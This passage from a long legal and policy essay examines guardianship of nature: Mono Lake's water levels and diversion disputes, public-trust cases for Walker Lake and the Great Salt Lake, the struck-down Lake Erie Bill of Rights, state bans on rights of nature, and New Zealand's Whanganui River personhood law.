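| June 2026 | 6,382.9 |
| Target | 6,392 |

The April 2026 figure is from LADWP (2026) and the June figure is from the Mono Lake Committee (2026). In 32 years the lake has risen less than half of the 17 feet the board wanted. Even the slower of the board's two forecasts predicted that the lake would reach 6,390 feet by 2022, but it was more than 11 feet below that.

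Bass, Graves and colleagues note in *Mono Lake in a Changing Climate*, a report the board commissioned from climate scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that LADWP kept to the limits and the lake still did not recover. According to press coverage collected in the Mono Lake Committee's *State Water Board’s March 17, 2026 meeting on Mono Lake makes headlines* (2026), the team estimates that the city's diversions keep the lake about 4 feet lower than it would otherwise be, and that climate change keeps it about 2.6 feet lower. The team also estimates that ending the diversions would roughly double the chance of reaching the target within 20 years. Diversions and climate change together account for about 6.6 of the missing 9 feet, so the 1994 forecasts were probably too hopeful as well.

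The city disputes this. LADWP's *Mono Basin Water Rights* (2026), a letter to the board, maintains that the weather affects the lake more than the diversions do. It cites a different model, in which the lake takes an average of 26 years to reach 6,391 feet with the diversions and 22 without them. This does not necessarily contradict UCLA's finding. Reaching that level four years sooner on average can greatly improve the odds of meeting a 20-year deadline, because many runs that would have just missed it now meet it. LADWP also objects that UCLA took its runoff estimates from a statewide model that had not been calibrated for the Mono Basin, then corrected the results to fit the lake's known history. That is a reasonable criticism of the exact figures but a weaker answer to the general point, since LADWP's preferred model also has the lake recovering sooner without the diversions.

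The two sides also dispute what the water is worth. The Mono Lake Committee's *April 1 Mono Lake level* puts the basin's share of the city's supply at only 1 to 3 per cent. LADWP replies that it has already cut its diversions by about 85 per cent since 1994, and that treated water from its regional supplier will cost more than $3,100 an acre-foot by 2036. At that price, replacing 16,000 acre-feet would cost about $50 million a year, and more than half of LADWP's customers live in disadvantaged communities. The same amount of water equals about a third of a foot of lake level a year. The Mono Lake Committee's *2026–2027 Mono Lake level forecast report* (2026) forecasts that the city will take all of it this year. An aqueduct tunnel also drains about 5,500 acre-feet of groundwater a year from the basin, bringing the total loss to about half a foot.

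### The hearing that has not happened

The board did not hold the hearing in 2014. When it amended the licences in 2021, the new text gave September 2020 as the date, which had already passed. During the drought of 2022, the Mono Lake Committee, the Mono Lake Kootzaduka’a Tribe and the state's wildlife department asked for immediate action. Board staff held a workshop in February 2023, and then a very wet winter raised the lake by several feet.

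On March 17, 2026, after hearing UCLA's results, the board told its staff to prepare for a hearing on whether to change the diversions, according to a notice from the State Water Board (2026). Staff held two online workshops in June, one on salt, shrimp and flies and the other on birds. In early December the State Water Board's *Mono Lake Basin* web page still listed no hearing date, and the 1994 limits remained in force.

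The board has done more for the streams. Its 2021 order requires new flows to restore about 20 miles of creek, and LADWP is spending over $50 million on a dam so it can release those flows. The lake is also more than 10 feet above its lowest level. LADWP points out that other salt lakes in the West are still falling.

### A trustee that issues the permits

A guardian for Mono Lake would have to serve the lake, whereas the board serves the public, which includes both the people who watch the gulls and the four million people in Los Angeles who drink the water. The board can lawfully decide that the city's need is greater, as long as it has considered the harm and avoided what it feasibly can. It had good reason to keep the tufa towers within reach of visitors, but a guardian might well have argued for a lake level of 6,405 feet and more room for ducks.

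The board is also the successor of the office that granted the permits in 1940. In its presentation *Mono Lake Modeling* (2026), the State Water Board accepts that its predecessor ignored the public trust. Whenever it finds the lake too low, it is correcting its own or its predecessor's decision. Justice Frank Richardson, who dissented from part of the 1983 ruling, considered this an advantage. He thought that only the agency that had issued the licences knew enough to weigh the competing interests, and he would have required the plaintiffs to go there first. The majority let people choose between the board and the courts, so they can go to court if the board does nothing.

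California's attorney general argued in 1983 that the public trust covered every public use of water, wherever people used it. The aim was to keep the state's powers as wide as possible, not to advocate for the lake. The court rejected the argument because the trust would then have put no limit on the state.

The lake has no fund of its own. The board secures restoration by writing duties into LADWP's licences, and members of the public who want to challenge the board must find their own lawyers. Going to court can also be slow, and the plaintiffs who sued in 1979 waited 15 years for the order.

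### Walker Lake and the Great Salt Lake

Other states do not have to follow California. Walker Lake in Nevada also has no outlet, and farmers upstream divert much of the river that feeds it. Smith's *Walker Lake and the Public Trust in Nevada's Waters* describes the loss of a trout fishery that once sustained the Walker River tribe. In 1994 Mineral County, where the lake lies, asked a federal court for a guaranteed minimum flow. A court decree had already divided the river's water among its users, so granting the request would mean taking some of it back.

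The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court asked the Nevada Supreme Court whether the public trust allowed the reallocation of water rights that a court had already settled. In *Mineral County v. Lyon County* (2020), the Nevada court held that the trust applied to every water right in the state but did not permit such reallocation. The legislature had made settled rights final so that their owners could rely on them, and state law already required the official who grants water rights to consider the public interest. In *Walker Lake Working Grp. v. Walker River Irrigation Dist* (2021), the Ninth Circuit then upheld the dismissal of the county's claim to the extent that it sought a reallocation.

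A duty to consider the public interest when granting new rights does little for a lake whose water other people already own. Mono Lake was in that position, and it recovered some of its water only because California's judges were willing to reopen old licences. Farmers need to know that they will keep their water next year, but Walker Lake's supporters can still try to buy water from those willing to sell.

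Utah's courts now face a similar dispute over the Great Salt Lake. In the opinion article *Utah is killing the Great Salt Lake*, Graham (2026) blames the lake's decline on wasteful water use and perverse tax incentives, and values the economy it supports at $1.9 billion. In 2023 conservation groups sued the state, arguing that it had breached its trust by letting people upstream take too much of the lake's water. To get that water back, they would probably need a rule closer to California's than to Nevada's. Restoring the water would also be harder in practice than at Mono Lake, where the state had to restrict a single city with other sources of supply. Many farms and towns draw on the rivers that feed the Great Salt Lake, and Utah would have to decide which of them should give up water.

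## The Lake Erie Bill of Rights

The Lake Erie Bill of Rights was an amendment to the city charter of Toledo, Ohio, that gave the lake legal rights and let any Toledo resident sue to enforce them. Voters approved it in February 2019, and a federal judge struck it down a year later, before anyone had used it. Toledo's campaigners tried to create new rights through a city vote, as dozens of other American communities have done since 2006, whereas the plaintiffs at Mono Lake had relied on a doctrine that California's courts already accepted.

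### Three days without tap water

In August 2014, Toledo officials warned residents not to drink the tap water because algae in Lake Erie, its source, had released toxins. The water stayed undrinkable for nearly three days. The algae feed on nutrients, mainly phosphorus, that wash off farm fields. Salzman (2024), in *Rights of Nature*, points out that the Clean Water Act exempts this runoff and that Ohio was unwilling to take effective measures. A citizen suit would not have helped either, because the farmers had no permit limits to violate.

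A local group, Toledoans for Safe Water, wrote the charter amendment with help from the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund (CELDF), a non-profit that drafts rights-of-nature laws. Campaigners collected more than ten thousand signatures, which forced a special election. About 60 per cent of the 16,215 voters were in favour. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the amendment, puts turnout at 9 per cent in *This is Not a Close Call*. The low turnout matters because roughly 10,000 people, about as many as had signed the petition, approved a law for a lake that borders four states and two countries.

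### What the charter gave the lake

*Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2020) describes the amendment's main provisions. The amendment gave Lake Erie and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve", and gave Toledo's residents rights to a clean and healthy environment and to local self-government. The city or any resident could sue businesses and governments anywhere to enforce these rights, and offenders would pay the maximum fine allowed by state law. Conflicting state laws and permits would have no force in Toledo, and the drafters meant the amendment to override federal permits too. Salzman adds that a company accused of a violation would lose its status as a legal person and could raise no defence.

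Any Toledo resident could therefore speak for the lake, and nobody was responsible for appointing these spokesmen, dismissing them or choosing between them. They did not need the familiarity with the place that Justice Douglas asked for in the Mineral King case. Yet an angler in Michigan or Ontario who had fished the lake for decades could not sue under the amendment.

### The farm's lawsuit

The day after the election, Drewes Farms Partnership, which grows crops in four counties near Toledo, asked the federal court to declare the amendment invalid. The state of Ohio joined the case a few months later. The city defended the amendment but agreed to an order suspending it until the case ended.

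Judge Jack Zouhary rejected the city's argument that neither the farm nor the state had standing. Drewes Farms spreads fertiliser in the lake's watershed, which arguably infringed the lake's right to flourish, and the likely target of a law does not have to wait for someone to enforce it before suing. The judge thought the risk of enforcement particularly high because any Toledo resident could sue on the lake's behalf. That provision therefore made it easier for the farm to establish standing. Ohio had standing because the amendment had, at least on paper, already cancelled some state laws within the city.

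Zouhary then ruled that Toledo's amendment was too vague under the Fourteenth Amendment, which invalidates laws that leave people of ordinary intelligence guessing what is forbidden. Other courts had struck down a Cincinnati ban on gathering on pavements in a way that annoyed passers-by, and a Michigan township's rule limiting ice-free water around a dock to a "reasonable radius". Zouhary found Toledo's amendment less clear than either. He could not tell whether it prohibited catching fish, planting corn, driving a petrol car or removing invasive species. He thought the drafters had avoided the hard choices between environmental protection and economic activity.

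The judge also found that Toledo had exceeded its powers. Ohio's constitution lets cities govern their own internal affairs, but he wrote that "Lake Erie is not a pond in Toledo". A city law to protect the lake is generally void if it conflicts with state law. He said the decision was "not a close call" and struck down the whole amendment.

### How far the reasoning reaches

Zouhary objected to the law's vague wording and did not rule that a lake cannot hold rights. He found the residents' own rights to a healthy environment and to self-government too vague as well, so his objection did not depend on who held the rights. A more precise law could meet it, for example by capping the phosphorus each farm may release or requiring an agency to set the cap, so that farmers would know what was illegal. But many rights-of-nature laws use phrases like "exist and flourish", and a court that followed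 Zouhary would probably reject those that impose fines without specifying what people must do.

Better drafting cannot overcome the limits on the city's powers. Zouhary suggested that Toledo could follow Madison, Wisconsin, which restricted phosphorus fertiliser within its own limits and won when opponents sued. The advice was legally sound, but following it would have done little for the lake because most of the farmland whose runoff feeds the algae lies outside Toledo. A state legislature would not be confined to the city's boundaries. CELDF's *We are Nature* describes a Great Lakes Bill of Rights, introduced in New York's legislature and modelled on Toledo's, that would recognise rights for all the state's waters. If it passed, farmers could still challenge it as too vague.

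### The lake since the vote

A few months before the ruling, Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, announced a water quality programme called H2Ohio, citing Lake Erie's algae as the leading example of the problems it would address. Some supporters of the amendment told reporters that its aim had been to push politicians to act. Salzman thinks the strategy may have worked, but notes that the state might have acted anyway and that losing campaigners have a reason to describe defeat as part of the plan.

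Toxic algae still bloom in the western part of the lake. The bloom's size varies widely from year to year, largely with how much phosphorus spring rain washes off the fields, so one summer with a small bloom would be weak evidence that H2Ohio was working. The amendment cannot have reduced the algae directly, because nobody ever enforced it against a farm.

### State bans

Ohio's legislature banned lawsuits by or on behalf of nature in the 2019 state budget, and the ban took effect four months before the judge's ruling. CELDF's *Defending the Rights of Lake Erie* alleges that a Chamber of Commerce lobbyist requested the ban at the last moment. Three other states have since passed their own bans.

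| State | Year | What the ban covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2019 | Lawsuits by nature or an ecosystem, or on its behalf, in the state's main trial courts |
| Florida | 2020 | Local laws that recognise rights for animals, plants, waters or anything else in nature |
| Idaho | 2022 | Personhood for "environmental elements", artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects |
| Utah | 2024 | Personhood for artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land, plants, nonhuman animals, weather and several other things |

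Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Standing of nature or ecosystem*, state agencies can still enforce pollution and conservation laws, and people can presumably still sue over harm to themselves. But in the courts the section covers, only the state can now act for the lake itself. The campaigners had turned to the ballot because they thought the state was failing to do so.

Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is the broadest of the four. It forbids courts, the legislature and local councils to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven categories, including artificial intelligence and bodies of water. Personhood here includes obligations as well as rights, so a Utah court apparently could not hold an AI system liable in its own name, or make a river pay for a flood, as Stone once suggested. The bill passed the House 58 to 11 and the Senate 19 to 6, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill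 to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which had gone to court in New York for an elephant called Happy, sued in January 2025 to overturn the Utah statute. Davis reports in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that the group argues legislators may not dictate to judges how the common law develops, and that the bill's author wanted to define a person as a human being. Companies do not fit that definition, but the statute leaves them off its list of entities that cannot be legal persons, and Idaho's ban expressly preserves their status. So neither state has adopted the principle that only humans can be legal persons. Utah's ban also does not block the lawsuit over the Great Salt Lake, because the plaintiffs rely on the state's duties as trustee and do not need the lake to be a person.

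### Other American attempts

Tamaqua, a former coal-mining borough in Pennsylvania, passed the first of these laws in September 2006 to stop a company from dumping sewage sludge and other waste in an old mine pit. The ordinance made "natural communities, and ecosystems" persons for the purpose of enforcing their civil rights (Whole Community News, *CELDF releases 1st ‘State of Rights of Nature Report’*, 2026). No court has enforced it. The same article counts more than 60 local governments and tribal nations in the United States, and more than 35 countries, that now recognise rights of nature in some form. *The Puzzling Persistence of Nature’s Rights* (Bookman, 2025) examined 119 American laws, some only proposed, and found that no court had ever recognised the rights in them.

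In Orange County, Florida, 89 per cent of voters approved rights for the county's waters in November 2020. The governor had signed a state ban on such rights four months earlier, as one clause in a 111-page bill, and voters seemed not to know about it, according to Inside Climate News' *Two Lakes, Two Streams and a Marsh Filed a Lawsuit in Florida*. When a developer obtained a permit to fill wetlands, the campaigner Charles O'Neal sued in the names of two lakes, two streams and a marsh. A judge dismissed the case because of the ban, and Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in *Wilde Cypress Branch v. Hamilton* (2024). Unlike Zouhary, the Florida judges did not need to find fault with the drafting. Another Florida court rejected a similar measure in Titusville that nearly 83 per cent of voters had supported, WUSF (2024) reported. The city government had argued against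 the measure.

In September 2017, members of Deep Green Resistance sued Colorado in federal court without relying on a local law. They sued as "next friends" of the Colorado River and asked the judge to declare that the river could hold rights. The state attorney general's office asked the court to dismiss the case and warned the activists' lawyer that it might seek penalties against him. He withdrew the case that December, so no court ruled on the river's rights.

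Tribes have a better legal position than cities because their powers do not come from a state. In 2018 the White Earth Band of Ojibwe in Minnesota adopted a law giving rights to manoomin, or wild rice, a staple food of the Anishinaabe people. CELDF, which helped write it, calls it the first law to secure rights for a particular plant species. In 2021 the band sued state officials in its own tribal court, with manoomin as the lead plaintiff, over a permit to pump groundwater during construction of an oil pipeline. The tribal appeals court ended the case the next year because the officials had acted outside the reservation.

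*Laboratories of the Future* (Kronk Warner and Lillquist, 2023) explains that this difficulty arises because tribes generally cannot regulate nonmembers. The US Supreme Court allows exceptions for nonmembers who do business with the tribe, and for conduct on privately owned land within a reservation that threatens the tribe's welfare. A tribe could use the second exception against a polluter inside its reservation, but water and pollution often come from outside. The Rappahannock Tribe in Virginia now faces a similar problem. It is asserting the Rappahannock River's rights against a state permit that lets a county take up to 9 million gallons a day for industry (Trilling, 2026, *Is “rights of nature” the right phrase?*).

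Unlike Toledo, the town of Nederland, Colorado, appointed guardians. Its trustees recognised the rights of Boulder Creek in 2021, and in 2024 they let an advisory board name two residents as guardians to attend town meetings and report on the watershed. The guardians could not sue. Within months, a group that had campaigned for the creek's rights went to court against a dam the town wanted to build, and the trustees unanimously repealed all the rights-of-nature resolutions. The same officials had created the creek's rights, approved how its guardians would be chosen and planned the dam, so the rights lasted only until they conflicted with the town's interests.

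### Why campaigners keep trying

CELDF acknowledges much of this. Its *State of Rights of Nature 2026 Report* (2026) describes a movement on "shaky ground" after twenty years, facing state bans and governments that use its language without protecting anything. The *Mid-Year Impact Report 2026* (2026) adds that rights of nature have not slowed ecological destruction worldwide, and attributes this to an economic system that treats nature as property. It also reports that in May 2026 voters in Lane County, Oregon, rejected a law giving rights to watersheds after opponents, by CELDF's account, had spent $500,000 against it.

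Bookman interviewed 32 activists and found that most wanted to stop a particular local project and seldom expected to win in court. Sometimes the project is stopped even when they lose in court. Grant Township in Pennsylvania passed a law in 2014 to keep out a well for fracking waste, and a federal judge struck down part of it the following year. But in 2020, according to CELDF, state regulators revoked the well's permit, citing the township's law. The operator plugged the well in 2023.

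Salzman notes that farmers spent tens of thousands of dollars challenging these laws, and he asks whether lawyers should promote laws they expect to fail in court. The lawyer Thomas Linzey, who has drafted many such laws, told Salzman that he writes only laws he believes communities can enforce. In an earlier interview with Bookman, he said that "losses can be leveraged" as proof that the legal system is hostile.

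## The Whanganui River and the two people who speak for it

The Whanganui River runs about 290 kilometres through New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. Since 2017 it has been a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua, and an Indian court soon cited its example. Parliament created an office, Te Pou Tupua, held by two people, and only they can exercise the river's legal rights, whereas any resident of Toledo could have gone to court for Lake Erie. Like Stone's guardian, they speak for the river and manage a fund. But the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* (2017), which created the office, mainly settles a Māori claim to the river that dates back more than a century.

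### The claim behind the Act

In 1840, Māori chiefs and representatives of the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. Whanganui Iwi, the Māori tribe (iwi) whose ancestors lived along the river, have always maintained that they never willingly gave up their rights in it. They began petitioning Parliament in the nineteenth century.

In the Act, the Crown, which in New Zealand means the state, makes a long list of admissions. From the mid-1880s, it removed the weirs that Whanganui Iwi used to catch eels and lampreys, so that steamboats could pass. The weirs had supplied much of the iwi's food, and some people who tried to protect them received criminal convictions. A 1903 statute declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. The Crown and others dug large amounts of gravel from the river without paying compensation.

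Whanganui Iwi pursued their claim to the riverbed through several courts and a royal commission between 1938 and 1962. Several rulings found that they had held the bed in 1840, but they did not get it back through the litigation. English law had also required them to claim the bed as a piece of land, although they regarded the river as a whole that could not be divided into bed, banks and water. The Crown later diverted the river's headwaters into the Tongariro hydroelectric scheme without consulting them, and now accepts that this breached the Treaty.

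The two sides signed a settlement in 2014, and Parliament put it into law in March 2017. Whanganui Iwi received an apology and the right to carry on customary activities, such as building eel weirs, without many of the usual permits. The river received a fund and ownership of the parts of its bed that the Crown had owned. In return, the Act settled Whanganui Iwi's claims about the river that arose from anything the Crown did before September 21, 1992.

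Legal personhood was partly an attempt to explain the bond between the Whanganui River and its people to Pākehā, New Zealanders of European descent. In an interview for *Legal personhood of the Whanganui Awa* (Ireland, 2021), a master's dissertation at Lincoln University in New Zealand, a planning consultant recalled how the chair of the tribal trust had explained the choice. According to the consultant, the chair said the negotiators had spent decades looking for a way to describe this bond, and chose a legal person because it was the closest idea that Pākehā would understand.

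### The river's status and four values

The Act defines Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole" that runs from the mountains to the sea and includes all the river's physical and metaphysical elements. It also includes the river's tributaries and connected lakes and wetlands. This definition settles what counts as part of the river, a question that had troubled Stone.

Four values, together called Tupua te Kawa, guide anyone who acts for the river:

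- The river is a source of physical and spiritual sustenance, for its natural resources and for its communities.
- It flows as one living whole from the mountains to the sea.
- The iwi and hapū of the river have a connection with it that nobody can take away, and a responsibility for its health. A Whanganui saying puts this as "I am the River and the River is me".
- Small and large streams join to form one river, and its many communities should work together for its health and well-being.

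The Act defines "health and well-being" to include social, cultural, economic and environmental well-being. A farmer or a tour operator can therefore argue that a profitable business on the river also serves health and well-being. The definition gives the office a broader task than a guardian responsible only for the water and the fish would have.

Public officials must consider the river's status and values, but how much weight they must give them depends on the decision. When a regional council writes a plan for land or water, it must "recognise and provide for" them. When it decides on a resource consent, a permit for a particular activity such as discharging waste, it need only "have particular regard" to them. Ireland argues that this weaker wording limits what the Act can achieve, because councils allow or refuse individual projects through consents.

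The council must also explain in writing how it met these duties. It may refuse a consent because of the river's status, but it is not required to. A council that considers the river carefully and then approves the discharge has probably complied.

### Land, water and the power scheme

Te Awa Tupua owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, except for roads, railways, structures and a few other areas. Nobody can sell this land while it remains part of the riverbed. Private owners kept their sections of the bed and can transfer them to the river only if they and Te Pou Tupua agree in writing. The transfer from the Crown did not give the river ownership of the water, fish or wildlife.

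Suppose an irrigation company wants to pump water through a pipe fixed to a part of the riverbed owned by Te Awa Tupua. The council decides whether the company may take the water. The council may treat Te Pou Tupua as an "affected person", which gives the office a say in the application, but the company does not need the office's consent to use the water. It may need that consent for the pipe, because the pipe would sit on the river's land. The office lacks even this power where the bed was part of a national park or reserve before 2017, because the conservation authorities still manage those places.

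The Act includes a useful safeguard against a guardian who agrees too easily. Normally, when an affected person approves an application in writing, the council ignores the project's effects on that person. If Te Pou Tupua approves one, the council must still consider every effect on the river. Officials can therefore still protect the river if Te Pou Tupua mistakenly approves a project, whereas under Stone's scheme the river could lose its claim through a guardian's mistake in court.

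The Act did not end the diversion of the headwaters. When New Zealand's Parliament made the river a legal person, it recorded that the diversion "remains a significant grievance". But unlike California's judges at Mono Lake, it protected existing water permits, along with other resource consents and the rights of state-owned and partly state-owned companies. This was probably necessary to reach an agreement. The hydroelectric scheme that uses the diverted water contributes significantly to the country's electricity, and the Crown described the settlement as a "significant compromise" by Whanganui Iwi. The river's status should count for more when the scheme's operator needs new consents, because the Act protects only those that existed in 2017.

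### How the office works

The eight iwi with interests in the river, including Whanganui Iwi, nominate one of the two members of Te Pou Tupua. The Minister for the Environment nominates the other on behalf of the Crown, after consulting colleagues. For the first appointment, the minister for Treaty negotiations had this job. Each side must ask the other to comment on its proposed nominee, and the two sides then appoint both people jointly. A nominee must have the standing, skills and knowledge for the work.

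Both members must act in the interests of Te Awa Tupua, whoever nominated them. They speak for the river, promote its health, look after its land and run its fund. They can take part in any official process that affects the river if the law would entitle them to, and they have the legal capacity to go to court in its name. They must also find ways to consult the river's iwi and hapū and report to them. The Act does not specify what happens if the two members disagree.

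Members serve renewable three-year terms. The Crown and the iwi must agree to remove a member, so a minister who dislikes the office's position on a project cannot dismiss anyone without the iwi's consent. Nor can the iwi remove a member who still has the minister's confidence. The two sides also decide whether to pay members and how much.

As a legal person, the river can owe money as well as receive it. Te Pou Tupua is responsible for the river's liabilities, but its members do not have to pay them personally if they acted in good faith. The Act excuses the river from the cost of cleaning up pollution from the period when the Crown owned the bed, and from liability for existing structures and public access. If Te Pou Tupua cannot pay a bill, it must inform the tribal trust and ministers, who may help but have no duty to.

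New Zealand's Auditor-General audits the office. The office's annual report goes to the chair of the tribal trust and to a minister, who presents it to Parliament. This partly solves Stone's problem of who would oversee the guardian, because the people who have depended on the river for generations receive the accounts and can ask questions about them.

### The river's fund

Waatea News' *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (2017) reported that the Crown put $30 million into Te Korotete, a fund for the river. Te Pou Tupua takes advice and then decides who receives grants, but it has to distribute the Crown's money through open competition. It has more freedom with the fund's income and with gifts from other donors, and may use these to cover its own costs.

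The office cannot simply spend the $30 million on lawyers or scientists to oppose a new dam, but it can start restoration work without first proving in court that somebody damaged the river. The Gulf trustees received far more money, though only after a disaster and years of negotiation with BP.

### The strategy group and the tribal trust

Te Pou Tupua is one of several bodies that the settlement involves, and their names are easy to confuse.

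| Body | Who is on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Te Pou Tupua | Two people, whom the Crown and the river's iwi appoint jointly | Acts and speaks for the river |
| Te Karewao | Three people, chosen by the tribal trust, the other river iwi and the local councils | Advises Te Pou Tupua |
| Te Kōpuka | Up to 17 people from iwi, councils, industry and other groups | Writes a strategy for the river |
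| Ngā Tāngata Tiaki o Whanganui | The trustees of Whanganui Iwi's trust | Represents Whanganui Iwi |

The advisory group, Te Karewao, must act in the river's interests but cannot make decisions for Te Pou Tupua. It gains an extra member when a question concerns a particular stretch of the river.

In Te Kōpuka, the strategy group, people with competing interests bargain over the river. The tribal trust appoints one member, the river's iwi up to five and local councils up to four. The Department of Conservation, the national fishing and hunting council and the power company Genesis Energy have one seat each. The last four seats go to representatives of environmental, tourism, recreational and farming or other primary industry interests. The group should try to reach consensus, but if it can't, 75 per cent of those voting can decide. If all 17 members vote, a strategy needs 13 votes, so the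 six trust and iwi appointees could block it together, but the four council members could not.

Officials must have particular regard to the group's strategy. Councils must consider their own plans in light of it but do not have to change them.

The tribal trust serves a people, and its interests may differ from the river's. It has a legal right to make submissions and be heard at any hearing on a matter that affects the river. The Act recognises the trust's interest in the river as greater than the general public's, so the trustees do not have to show that a member has firm plans to use the river, as an American conservation group might. But the Act gives the trust no new right to be told about an application. The trust also provides Te Pou Tupua's administrative support unless the two agree otherwise, so the river's representatives depend on one of the groups most interested in their decisions.

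### Who has held the office

| Appointed | Members |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira |
| October 2021 | Keria Ponga and Turama Hawira |

Turia, a former minister, was a member of parliament from 1996 to 2014. Scoop's *Historic Inauguration Ceremony Welcomes Te Pou Tupua* describes Hawira as a tribal historian and reports that the pair took office in a ceremony beside the river before dawn. According to the Whanganui Chronicle, Hawira speaks the Whanganui dialect and was a director of a company that farms large areas of Māori-owned land.

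Turia stepped down in 2021, and Ponga replaced her (RNZ, *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River*, 2021). The new terms were for three years. Under a November 2022 amendment, members whose terms run out stay in office until the Crown and the iwi reappoint or replace them. This keeps the river represented while the two sides negotiate, but it also lets them put off a decision indefinitely.

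Ponga was a senior adviser at Te Puni Kōkiri, the government ministry that now administers the Act. The members' other work gives them useful knowledge and contacts. It also means they are not independent of the state and the local economy in the way Stone wanted his guardians to be.

In Waatea News' *Kaitiaki give voice to Whanganui awa* (2021), the chair of the tribal trust, Sheena Maru, said that having people to speak for the river was changing how others saw it. She described the members' main task as making sure decision-makers know the river's values and consider the voices of its people. This role is more modest than bringing lawsuits and is hard to assess from outside, because the only visible result of a successful conversation with a council may be a better plan.

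### What changed in planning

Ireland's dissertation is the closest look at whether the Act changed decisions in its first four years. She interviewed seven people: two tour operators who owned land by the river, a farm consultant, a Department of Conservation employee, a public-sector planner and two private planning consultants. She asked how the Act had affected their work and rated its influence as low, medium or high.

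The organisations had changed more than the individuals. The Department of Conservation had to place a marker in the river to show how far upstream people could fish. An employee said staff would once have spoken only to the council, but now they talked to the tribal trust first. Staff also wanted to put up a sign where īnanga, a small native fish, lay their eggs, and expected to design it with the local iwi. The employee found that decisions took longer but thought they were better.

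The private consultants had gone further. They used to ask affected people for their views near the end of a project, but now spoke to hapū before designing anything. They also invited hapū members onto construction sites to watch crews install sediment controls and rescue fish. No rule required them to do all this. One of the tour operators had begun to ask how they would like to be treated if they were the river, and so planted trees. The other had always seen the river as a spiritual being, so the Act changed nothing for them. The farm consultant had been protecting waterways for 35 years.

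One of the consultants' applications shows both the improvement and its limits. A washout had damaged a culvert, a pipe that carries a stream under a state highway, and a government body wanted to replace it. The consultants brought hapū representatives to the site, and the representatives mainly asked that the work be finished quickly, before more sediment washed into the river. In the application, the consultants then assessed the project against the river's four values. But the tribal trust had made clear that only the hapū could make that assessment, and the hapū had not given formal written approval. The parties suggested that the hapū could assess the project separately or give a statement after the work was finished.

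A late statement would help little if the hapū found a serious problem. Here, though, the river's interests were fairly obvious, since nobody wanted the bank to keep eroding. A new dam or a large discharge would be a much harder test of the system.

The public-sector planner supported the Act but wanted a clearer method for applying its values. The strategy was supposed to provide some of this guidance. Parliament had given the group 18 months from the settlement date to publish a draft, yet in 2021, after more than four years, the strategy was still in development. Several of Ireland's interviewees also thought the public knew too little about the Act.

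Her sample was small, and the people in it were describing their own behaviour. She did not interview any member of Te Pou Tupua or anyone representing the tribal trust, and they might have judged the new consultations less favourably. It is also hard to separate the two office-holders' influence from that of the Act as a whole, because most of the conversations she describes were with hapū or the trust.

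Work on Whanganui's port gave planners a larger project to apply the Act to. In Whanganui District Council's *New leadership for Te Pūwaha*, the head of the port project calls it the first true exercise in managing a project under the river's new status. The team had taken steps to make the works comply with that status. However, a project's leader has an interest in describing it this way, and a port can harm an estuary even if it consults well.

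None of this evidence shows whether the river is healthier. Ireland studied decisions and took no measurements of the water. The Act sets no target for flow or pollution by which to judge the river's guardians, as the target level does for Mono Lake. The office's annual report must cover its work and finances, but it does not have to cover the state of the river.

### The planning laws of 2026

Much of the 2017 Act works through the Resource Management Act of 1991, under which councils write plans and grant consents. Tukaki (2026) reports in *TE KAUPAPA* that in September 2026 Parliament passed two bills to replace the 1991 Act, one covering planning and the other the natural environment.

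The Ministry for the Environment's *New Planning System factsheet 11* explains that officials under the new system will have to give "equivalent effect" to Treaty settlements that relied on the old law. Where the government and the tribal bodies had not agreed on the details by the time the bills passed, they were to keep negotiating. The river remains a legal person in any case, but the new system may change how often its representatives get a say and how much weight officials give their views.

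One risk is that the new system will require fewer permits. The Kahukuraariki Trust Board, which represents a different tribe, warned in its submission on the reforms that a right to take part in permit decisions loses value if there are fewer of them. It also objected to a higher threshold for deciding who is affected. Its argument also applies to Te Pou Tupua, because the office has no veto over water and depends on councils to treat it as an affected person. The explanatory text of New Zealand Parliament's *Natural Environment Bill* lists doubling renewable energy and upholding Treaty settlements among the reform's aims. Those two aims could conflict on the Whanganui, whose headwaters already feed a power scheme.

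Other recent laws have not changed the river's status. A 2024 statute that speeds up approvals for large projects amended the list of laws under which officials must "recognise and provide for" the river, apparently to add itself. In its legislation to settle the claims of Ngāti Hāua, a group on the upper river, New Zealand Parliament (2026) stated that the 2017 Act still applies. On September 3, 2026, Parliament approved a settlement with the last of the four large groups in the Whanganui region, covering warfare and lost land. According to New Zealand Government's *Crown settles with Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui* (2026), that group will receive $30 million in financial and commercial redress, $15.5 million for cultural revival and 27 significant sites.

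### Whose authority?

Some Māori critics think personhood gave Māori too little. Simon (2026), in *The limits of legal personhood*, argues that the Act honours Māori ideas about the river while leaving the state in charge of it. Officials must consult Māori and consider their values, but still make the decisions. Simon also objects that the river becomes a legal subject only through state-approved human representatives. He wants Māori authority over land and water to be the basis of government there, and regards the settlement as a symbolic reconciliation that hides continuing disputes.

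The rules on water support him. The iwi's nominee can neither stop the diversion nor refuse a new permit to take water, and Parliament can rewrite the Act. His complaint about human representatives is less convincing as an objection to this law in particular, because people would also have to interpret the river's needs under the Māori authority he prefers. The difference would be who chooses them. The 2017 Act gives the iwi an equal part in that choice, and the Crown cannot appoint or remove anyone without them, which is considerably more than consultation. But this matters less when the people chosen have so little power over the river's water.

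### Te Urewera and Taranaki Maunga

New Zealand had already tried a stronger form of guardianship in 2014, when Parliament made Te Urewera, a forested former national park on the North Island, a legal person with a board to act for it. Tūhoe, the area's main tribe, now appoints six of the board's nine members and the Crown appoints three. In September 2026, a settlement with another local tribe added about 12,000 hectares to Te Urewera (New Zealand Government, *Crown settles with Ngāti Ruapani mai Waikaremoana*, 2026).

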